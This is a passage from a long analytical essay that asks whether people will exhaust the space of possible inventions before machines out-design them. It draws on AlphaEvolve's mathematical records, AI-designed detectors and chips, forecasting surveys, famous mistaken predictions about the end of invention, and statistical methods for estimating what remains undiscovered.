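In a follow-up study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It again matched most records and beat several. The researchers acknowledge that experts could probably have made some of the same improvements with traditional methods. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and beating the published record on one of the simpler problems cost only a few dollars in language model fees. A record beaten that cheaply had probably survived because few people had tried hard to beat it, which suggests that people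 could have reached these results themselves.

The low cost doesn't include some human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to find constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. A badly written scoring program rewards the wrong thing, and people may notice only when they look at the results.

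In Georgiev and colleagues' study, machines did most of the work on one of the problems, finite field Kakeya, which asks how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second Google system proved it correct, and a third translated the proof into a form that a computer could check.

### One multiplication fewer

Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, in graphics and AI, for example. The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 matrices, so his method can be used twice, which takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications.

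AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications instead of 49. The saving grows with larger matrices, because the same method can be used to multiply their blocks, and the blocks within those. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, it applies at five levels and saves about 10 per cent of the multiplications.

Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting for 56 years. They note that people already had methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those methods don't work on blocks and so fall outside this setting. Davis also objected that AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes three ordinary multiplications. For ordinary matrices, the method would therefore need between 50 and 144 multiplications, which is more than Strassen's.

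He wrote that on 2 June 2025. Later that month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a method that avoids the problem. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) followed in March 2026, again with 48 multiplications. Work that had seemed stuck since 1969 therefore advanced three times in less than a year.

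Novikov and colleagues list 16 matrix sizes, and AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 of them. For 3×3 matrices it only matched the existing record of 23 multiplications. Nobody knows whether 22 would be enough, even though the problem is tiny by engineering standards and people have worked on it for decades.

Davis doubts that the new methods have much practical value. If he is right, people may already have found nearly every design worth the effort, though not every possible one. However, Google did benefit from using AlphaEvolve on its own systems, which freed 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, according to Davis's summary. A gain that small is worth having only at a huge scale, like the last fraction of a per cent of efficiency in a very large motor.

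### Reports of success

Published comparisons probably make machines look better than they are, because researchers rarely write a paper about a search that found nothing. Davis noticed that AlphaEvolve's developers published the 13 problems on which it had set a record, but not the 37 or more on which it hadn't, saying they wanted "to avoid clutter". Georgiev and colleagues later reported failures as well as successes. They found that the system works best when small changes to a design produce small changes in its score, and that it sometimes does poorly otherwise.

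Even a complete list of results would be a biased sample. Mathematicians suggested the problems because they found them interesting, and every problem needed a score that a computer could calculate. AlphaEvolve improved about a fifth of the first set, but people may have missed a larger or smaller share of all designs.

The bias matters less in judging whether people had finished a particular search, because one better design shows that they had not, however many failed searches went unreported.

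### Detectors for gravitational waves

Events such as collisions between black holes send out gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by splitting a laser beam between two arms, each four kilometres long, and comparing the light that returns. People designed its layout and used computers mainly to tune details such as the power of the laser.

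In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for better detector layouts. One laser, four mirrors or beam splitters and two light detectors can be arranged in 3,000 ways, and ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million. For each arrangement, a designer must also choose distances and reflectivities. The researchers simulated a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that can imitate a great many of these arrangements. For example, making a mirror perfectly transparent removes it from the design. A computer could then search by adjusting a few hundred numbers instead of trying arrangements one by one.

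The search took 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on a single processor. Krenn and colleagues report 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, even after they retuned Voyager for each purpose. (Their counts for the four purposes add up to 59.) The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager on average. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should record about 69 times as many of these events.

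The comparison relies on simulation, so a real detector might perform worse. But Krenn and colleagues kept to the limits on mirrors and laser power that apply to Voyager, and they think most of the designs would fit the existing sites without extreme changes. So people had probably missed some much better detectors.

The search also improved in sudden jumps after long periods of almost no progress. Anyone who had stopped it during one of those periods could easily have concluded that nothing was left to find.

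These designs are weaker evidence of machines surpassing people. Krenn and colleagues call their method artificial intelligence, but they devised the grid, decided what to measure and adapted a standard optimisation method for the computer to carry out, so the designs are human discoveries on the definition used here. The researchers later worked out why several of the designs perform well. Most of those they examined give each arm its own laser, so one design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser.

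### Chips that people struggle to interpret

To design chips for wireless communication, engineers at Princeton trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal would handle radio waves. A search program then used the predictions to try out patterns. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that this takes hours, whereas a human designer would need weeks. Princeton University (2025) describes counterintuitive layouts that outperform traditional chips.

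The engineers built a few of the chips, and they worked. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, told The Engineer (*AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*) that the structures look random and that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

Human designers usually combine parts whose behaviour they already understand, which makes a chip easier to analyse but leaves most patterns untried. The Princeton chips suggest that at least some of the untried patterns are better. It is less clear who discovered them, because people devised the search but the network learned how to judge each pattern.

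The chips are also relevant to whether people can reach the whole design space. People can make a chip without understanding it, but an engineer who doesn't know why a design works will find it harder to adapt or repair. People who want to build on such designs may have to keep going back to the system that produced them.

Researchers have used similar methods for metasurfaces, thin sheets with small structures that control how they reflect, absorb or transmit radio waves. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes three that were designed with a neural network and then built. One has a bandwidth (the range of frequencies it handles well) equal to 54 per cent of its central frequency. The designs show that earlier published figures weren't the limit, but this is another problem chosen because there was a record to beat.

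### Mathematics as a stand-in for design

AlphaEvolve used language models from early 2025, and newer ones have gone well beyond finding better packings. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 with resolving many of the problems Erdős left behind. It also lists ten results from Astra, an internal OpenAI model. One proves the existence of non-sofic groups, which are infinite systems of symmetries that finite ones can't approximate. Another disproves a long-standing conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes.

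Claims like these take more checking than AlphaEvolve's records. Anybody with a computer can confirm that 593 spheres fit without overlapping, but a long proof can be trusted only after other mathematicians or a proof-checking program have checked every step. Even a correct solution may not be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, and the mathematician who keeps the list replied that the model had found solutions already published.

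If the results hold up, they show that machines can now solve some problems that good mathematicians failed to solve for decades. This is the best evidence here that machines could soon surpass people in at least one demanding field. But mathematics is an imperfect guide to engineering because in mathematics, as with the busy beaver, testing is fast and the question stays the same.

AlphaEvolve typically tries thousands of programs, which a computer can score automatically. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside the system's scope.

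Simulation makes engineering more like mathematics in fields where physicists know the equations well, which may be why detectors and wireless chips are among the clearest successes. It helps much less with medicines, because nobody can yet simulate a whole patient.

Machines will therefore probably surpass people in mathematics before they surpass them in most kinds of engineering. How long the gap lasts depends on how much of engineering people can turn into problems a computer can score.

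### Thorstad on harder ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives several reasons to expect machines to slow down as well. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. For example, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He accepts that machines would cope better than people with a growing stock of knowledge. But he calls the underlying difficulty "a feature of problems, not agents", so it would remain whoever did the research.

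He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm become infinitely fast and the rest doesn't change, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. More computing power may not help much. Researchers found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling.

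Thorstad argues against Good's intelligence explosion, though he is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence. His argument is strong against the fastest versions of the explosion, but it gives little support to the claim that people will exhaust the design space first. As ideas become harder to find, human researchers slow down too, so the difficulty doesn't favor people unless it slows machines more.

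The two debates also involve very different timescales. Thorstad notes that if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for most accounts of an intelligence explosion. That growth would still be far too fast for people to finish their search first if they needed several centuries.

The knowledge equation from the growth models gives a rough idea of how much his points matter. With a constant number of human researchers and growth starting at 1 per cent a year, productivity doubles in 233 years. If machines did the same work ten times as fast, it would double in 23 years. If a tenth of the work, such as waiting for clinical trials, could not go any faster, research as a whole would still speed up 5.3 times, but the doubling would take 44 years, nearly twice as long as without the bottleneck.

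Machines can also improve the systems they depend on. AlphaEvolve found a way to cut the training time of Gemini, the family of language models it uses, by 1 per cent. That alone is far too little to start an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad would expect the next 1 per cent to be harder. Good did not settle whether such gains can outpace the growing difficulty.

### People who use the machines

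In his article for Arab News, Frey argues that machines would have to outperform people who are using machines. He says people and AI systems have different blind spots, so the two together should continue to beat either alone. The amateur who defeated the best Go programs had help from a computer.

Frey may be right for a long time, but that wouldn't show that people will exhaust the space of possible technologies before machines out-design them. If engineers rely on a learning system to propose designs and contribute mainly by catching its mistakes, many of the discoveries belong to the system. People would still be useful, and perhaps essential, but they wouldn't be the ones exhausting the space.

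His point about practical knowledge supports the claim better. Manufacturers from several countries sent delegations to Henry Ford's factories because they couldn't learn his production methods from a blueprint. Much of the knowledge lay in routines and in the experience of people on the shop floor. A machine with excellent ideas but no access to such knowledge might therefore fall short in manufacturing, which would delay the date when machines surpass people in nearly all fields. The need for practical knowledge would also slow human inventors, who have to learn it from one another by visiting, watching and practising.

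### Forecasts and the time people would need

Researchers have answered many surveys about human-level AI, and their answers depend heavily on the question. Thorstad cites two surveys from 2016. In one, the typical AI researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 90 per cent chance within 100. In the other, which covered highly cited researchers, the corresponding dates were 2050 and 2070.

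In a larger survey in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of this 69-year difference must come from the wording.

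Neither question is specifically about design. Doing every task better than people would include designing better, so on the first definition machines would surpass people at design by 2047 at the latest. They could do so earlier, because a machine can design engines very well without being able to repair one or being cheap. Researchers who build AI systems also have no special record of forecasting them well, and extending a curve can lead to bad predictions. Thorstad mentions a famous model from 1960 in which the world's population becomes infinite by 2026.

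These dates leave human inventors little time. The growth equation shows how far human research alone would have raised productivity by each of them, if growth starts at 1 per cent a year:

| Machines surpass people in | Constant number of researchers | Researchers increase by 4 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2047 | 18 per cent above the present level | 26 per cent above |
| 2116 | 55 per cent above | About three times the present level |

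People could therefore finish by 2047 only if everything still worth finding would raise productivity by no more than about a quarter. Even if machines surpassed people two centuries later than the 2047 forecast, a constant number of human researchers would not quite have doubled productivity by then. People would finish sooner if little were left to find, but Go, matrix multiplication and gravitational-wave detectors all had more left to discover than it seemed.

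## Past judgments about the limits of technology

People have often underestimated how much was left to discover, but the famous examples differ more than lists of bad predictions suggest, and by themselves they don't justify dismissing every claim about the end of invention. Several were about science, one was about a single kind of machine, and nobody has traced the best-known quotation to the man who supposedly said it.

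### The patent commissioners

In 1843 Henry Ellsworth, the head of the US Patent Office, told Congress that the advance of invention "seems to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". According to *A Patently False Patent Myth* (Sass, 1989), he was exaggerating to show how fast the number of patents was growing. In the same report he outlined areas in which he expected more patents. His remark may be the origin of an old story about a patent official who resigned because there was nothing left to invent. Ellsworth did resign, in 1845, but he gave private business as his reason.

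A later patent commissioner, Charles Duell, supposedly declared in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. Sass traced this to a 1981 book of mistaken predictions, which gave no source. A 1984 collection copied it from that book, and in 1985 a company printed it in magazine advertisements. In his report for 1899, Duell asked Congress to improve the patent system and noted that annual patents had grown from 435 in 1837 to 25,527. Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented* reproduces Duell's 1902 remark that all earlier inventions would look insignificant beside those of the new century. O'Toole's *Anecdote Origin* (2023) reports that many researchers have looked for evidence that either commissioner made the statement and found nothing significant.

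The 1984 book collected experts' errors, and correct judgments that something couldn't be done rarely make entertaining reading. Famous mistakes are therefore a biased sample of past judgments, just as published successes are a biased sample of machine searches.

### Michelson, Stent and Horgan on science

The physicist Albert Michelson warned in an 1894 address, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, that it is never safe to say physics has no more marvels in store. He then said it seemed probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established", and that future advances would come mainly from applying them rigorously. In 1903 he wrote, less cautiously, that physicists had discovered all the more important fundamental laws, and that new discoveries were very unlikely ever to replace them. Relativity and quantum theory proved him wrong within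 about 25 years.

Michelson was partly right about where discoveries would come from. He expected precise measurements to reveal small exceptions to known laws, as when Lord Rayleigh found a new element by noticing that nitrogen from the air was slightly heavier than expected. He also expected technology to keep improving. He said a thousandth of an inch had mattered only in science twenty years earlier, but by 1894 an error of that size could ruin an engine. He asked who could say what accuracy people would need in another 20 or 200 years.

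The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent made a much broader claim in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), subtitled *A View of the End of Progress*. According to Kirkus Reviews, he argued that Western progress had depended on the work ethic and on the satisfaction of conquering a hostile nature, and that its accelerating success was about to undermine it. John Smart later made a similar suggestion, that people may lose interest in technology as it meets their needs. Research effort has kept growing, so neither has happened on a large scale so far.

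Stent's view of his own field has held up better, at least in outline. Biologists still think that genes are made of DNA and still use the genetic code worked out in the 1960s. But in an interview for Web of Stories, a molecular biologist from that period recalls believing that only routine work remained, and says this work turned out to raise important problems of its own. Most of the technology also came later. Researchers first joined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, found practical ways to read long stretches of it in 1977, and developed CRISPR gene editing in 2012. People can therefore settle the main principles of a science decades before making much use of them.

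The journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the era of profound scientific discoveries was over. In an introduction to Horgan's *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997), John Brockman writes that this applied particularly to pure science, rather than to applied science, technology and medicine. Horgan writes in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science* that he avoided predictions about applied science, apart from some ironic remarks about superintelligent machines. He now thinks applied science is petering out too, and cites the disputed 2023 finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive.

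Horgan's original claim has survived better than Michelson's. A columnist in the North Coast Journal thinks the only discovery since 1996 to contradict it is dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe. Whether that's true depends on which discoveries count as profound, and 30 years is a short time in the history of physics. In a column on applied science, the same writer says technology mostly hasn't advanced dramatically since 1996 either. This is much harder to believe now that there are mRNA vaccines and AI systems that write working software.

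None of these people claimed that technology had run out of things to invent. Huebner's projection, which nobody has tested properly, comes much closer.

### Newcomb on flying machines

In a magazine essay of October 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that people would not fly long distances in any machine made from "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force". He considered this demonstrated as completely as anything in physics. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903, two months after the essay appeared and more than two years before it was reprinted in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906).

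Newcomb's main argument was that larger flying machines are harder to keep in the air. Doubling every dimension of a machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing must carry twice as much. He concluded that the first successful flying machine would be tiny. In his 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he predicted that a watchmaker would build it and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

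The arithmetic is correct, but a larger machine can compensate by flying faster. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so a machine twice the size only needs to fly about 1.4 times as fast. It weighs eight times as much and, if its shape is equally efficient, needs about 11 times the engine power, which is why a light engine mattered so much.

Newcomb calculated that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second, but he couldn't see how the pilot would land, since the machine would fall as soon as it slowed down. The Wrights used curved wings with about five times that area and flew at only about 45 feet per second, slow enough to land on skids. Newcomb had also asked for a new metal, so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board. The Wrights instead stiffened their wings by bracing two layers of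 wood and cloth with struts and wires.

Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* lists no known source for two of the remarks most widely attributed to him: that heavier-than-air flight was impractical and that astronomy was nearing its limit. He allowed that the twentieth century might reveal natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird, but he was wrong to think they would need such a discovery. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, about Harry Atwood's 1911 journey, opens by recalling Newcomb's demonstration.

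### Failures of nerve and of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962), in *Hazards of Prophecy*, gives two reasons why people wrongly call things impossible. One is a *failure of nerve*, in which they have the relevant facts but can't accept what those facts imply. Clarke puts Newcomb in this group because earlier writers on aeronautics had already established the basic facts. This seems a little unfair, since Newcomb followed his reasoning to its conclusion but was wrong about speed and landing.

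In a *failure of imagination*, people reason correctly from the facts they have but don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever know what the stars are made of. Within decades astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight into its colours with a spectroscope. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, ridiculed the idea of using the energy inside atoms. He didn't foresee a nuclear reaction that would release more energy than it took to start, but researchers discovered uranium fission soon after his death in 1937 and built the first reactor in 1942.

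Failures of imagination are the greater danger for anyone who claims that invention is almost over, because critics can't check the claim against facts that nobody has discovered. They can correct a failure of nerve by checking the calculations against known facts, as they could have done with Newcomb's.

Clarke also proposed a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. However, a claim that something is impossible is easier to refute than a claim that it is possible. One working aeroplane was enough to refute Newcomb, but someone who says that a machine is possible can always reply that nobody has built it yet.

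### Technologies that never arrived

Clarke thought that too much imagination was much rarer than too little, but there are plenty of examples of it. Newcomb describes how the US Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Supporters ridiculed the scientists who called this absurd, though Newcomb thought it no more sensible than using dynamite to bring a high tide into New York Harbor. Newcomb himself thought that physicists might learn to control gravity by studying the ether, a substance that supposedly filled space. Physicists later abandoned the ether, and nobody has found a way to control gravity.

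Other expected technologies have been possible but too difficult or too expensive. In 1958 British researchers announced that they had probably achieved nuclear fusion in a machine called ZETA, and withdrew the claim within months. Nearly 70 years later, no fusion power station supplies electricity to the public. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 until 2003, but supersonic travel never became common because it cost too much. Nobody had built Good's ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Drexler's desktop factories still don't exist.

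It can take a long time to learn whether a hoped-for technology is impossible or only premature. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of a programmable computer in the nineteenth century but never finished building one. A dozen years after his death, his biographer wrote that it would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility forever. By the 1940s, engineers were building electronic computers on the same principles.

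Some limits have held, and mathematicians have proved a few of them. For thousands of years people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, until mathematicians proved it impossible. Newcomb was wrong about aeroplanes, but he rightly used this example to reject the argument "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible".

Past failures are also weak evidence about whether invention will ever end. Suppose a mine will run out of copper in 2100. Everyone who declares it empty before then will be wrong, but the copper will still run out. A long list of premature declarations is a good reason to distrust the next one, but not to think the supply is endless.

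### Murphy's golf ball

Tom Murphy, the physicist who calculated how long energy use could keep growing, made a similar point in *The Ball Comes to Rest* (Do the Math, March 2025). He was replying to people who say that past doubters were all wrong, so present ones probably are too. Murphy accepts that this logic is valid, but calls it lazy because it lets people avoid examining the evidence.

He imagines someone hitting a golf ball as hard as possible in a room with concrete walls, steel shelves and glass vases. Anyone could predict that the ball will come to rest, probably within ten seconds, because every collision takes energy from it, even though nobody could predict its path. Likewise, a hiker who dislodges a rock can judge from the slope roughly how long it will tumble without knowing where it will bounce.

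Murphy asks whether modern industrial society can last, not whether people will run out of inventions. He expects population decline, depleted fuels and ores, and ecosystem collapse to mostly end that society within about a century. If he is right, people will stop searching with much of the design space unexplored, so the claim that they will exhaust it before machines out-design them will be false even if machines never do.

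His argument applies to invention only if something slows inventors down as reliably as collisions slow a golf ball. Something similar happens with the efficiency of electric motors, because each improvement leaves less waste to eliminate. It is much less clear whether this happens for technology as a whole, because an invention leaves one fewer thing to find but can also make others possible or affordable, as the discovery of fission did.

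### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought there was a logical obstacle to any forecast of this kind. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument that Popper used against theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found laws of history:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
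3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can't be a theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Theories that claim to predict history in this way are therefore misguided.

McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

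The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper's reason for that step was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains that Popper admitted this wasn't a logical proof, but said he had a separate one, meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

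Even if Popper is right, people can still know some limits on what they will discover. An engineer today can't describe the best motor of 2126, because if she could, it would be a design of today. But she can predict that it won't deliver more energy than it takes in, without knowing anything about its design. Bostrom points out that ruling out even one scenario is a partial prediction. He adds that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. We may not know where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, but we may be confident that she will have arrived after five hours.

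Such a prediction still assumes that nobody will overturn conservation of energy, and that assumption is a claim about future knowledge. Popper's argument is a reason not to be completely certain of it, but the assumption is much safer than Comte's. Comte considered the methods astronomers then had and concluded that no method would ever work, whereas conservation of energy applies to every motor, including those nobody has thought of.

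Like Kauffman and Roli's argument about new uses, Popper's therefore leaves open whether people will one day have found everything important.

### One design and every design

Eric Drexler's *exploratory engineering*, a method for studying technologies that nobody can yet build, partly avoids Popper's problem. The engineer uses only well-established physical laws, chooses a design that is easy to analyse rather than the best one, and leaves generous margins for anything she can't calculate. If the design still works on paper, some machine with that capability is possible, although future engineers will probably build a better one.

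Decades before anyone reached orbit, a calculation could show that it was within reach. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation for rockets in 1903. It gives a rocket's gain in speed as v ln(m₀/m₁), where v is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the rocket's initial mass and m₁ is its mass after burning its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The rocket must therefore start out about 8.5 times as heavy as it finishes, so about 88 per cent of its initial mass must be fuel and oxygen. That is difficult but not absurd, and engineers can make it easier by dropping empty tanks on the way.

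One working design is enough to show that a technology is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every design. Newcomb considered flapping wings, flat planes, balloons and surfaces that whirl like a toy helicopter, but drew a conclusion about all possible combinations of known materials and machinery. Before hollow-core fibre passed the limit for solid glass, anyone who took that limit to apply to all optical fibres made the same mistake.

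A physical law can rule out every design that would exceed some limit, as Carnot's does for the efficiency of heat engines. To show that nothing important is left to invent, someone would need a law like that for every important capability. For software, no general procedure can even prove that a program is the shortest that will do its job.

Exploratory engineering can therefore show that the search is unfinished, but not that it is over. Bostrom concedes that the method won't always give a definite answer, and its results can be controversial. In 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly with Drexler about whether Drexler's molecular machines could work at all.

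### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much is missing from a record without knowing what is missing. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later wrote about the ultraintelligent machine, published a way to do this, now called the *Good–Turing method*. He based it on an idea Alan Turing had during their wartime codebreaking.

Suppose a naturalist records 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The method estimates the chance that her next butterfly will be a new species by dividing the number of species seen once by the total number of records, which gives 20/100, or 20 per cent. This is reasonable because if one of the 100 records were removed at random, there would be a 20 per cent chance that the other 99 didn't include its species, and one more butterfly should have roughly the same chance of being new.

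The method estimates how likely the next find is to be new, but not how many species remain to be found. The naturalist could expect about 20 single sightings if 54 fairly rare species each made up 1 per cent of the butterflies, and she would then have missed about 20 of those species. She could also expect about 20 if 20,000 very rare species together made up 20 per cent of the butterflies, but she would then have missed nearly all of them. Her next butterfly has about the same chance of being new in both cases, even though the second leaves about a thousand times as many species to find.

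Applied in the same way, if 20 of 100 recorded inventions had occurred only once, the chance that the next would be new would be about 20 per cent. But the method assumes that observers sample at random, again and again, from a collection that doesn't change. Inventors don't work this way:

- They try not to repeat earlier inventions, and patent offices are supposed to reject anything that isn't new. Nearly every patented invention therefore appears once, and the method would put the chance that the next is new at close to 100 per cent even if only one invention remained.
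- They look where they expect easy or profitable results, so the next invention is not a random choice from those that remain.
- Each invention can change what is possible. Nobody could have invented the telephone before people knew about electricity, however many times they had sampled the possible inventions.

Simultaneous discoveries seem to avoid the first problem, because the inventors didn't mean to repeat each other's work. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. If historians also knew how many inventions had only one inventor, they could try the Good–Turing method on the whole record.

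The estimate would still be unreliable. Many inventors abandon a project when they hear that somebody else has finished it, so the record contains too few repeats, which would make the estimate too high. But people who make the same discovery at the same time have usually read the same books and used the same instruments, so they are more likely to repeat each other than random searchers would be, which would make the estimate too low. Nobody knows which error is larger. At best, frequent repeats show that people are thoroughly searching what their existing knowledge puts within reach, and we can infer little from this about inventions that depend on knowledge they don't yet have.

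Repeated inventions would be better evidence if the inventors had no contact with each other. People in the Americas and Eurasia developed farming and writing independently, but that gives historians only two large samples, both from long before most modern technology. A machine that could invent across many fields without learning from any record of human engineering would provide a third, but nobody has built one.
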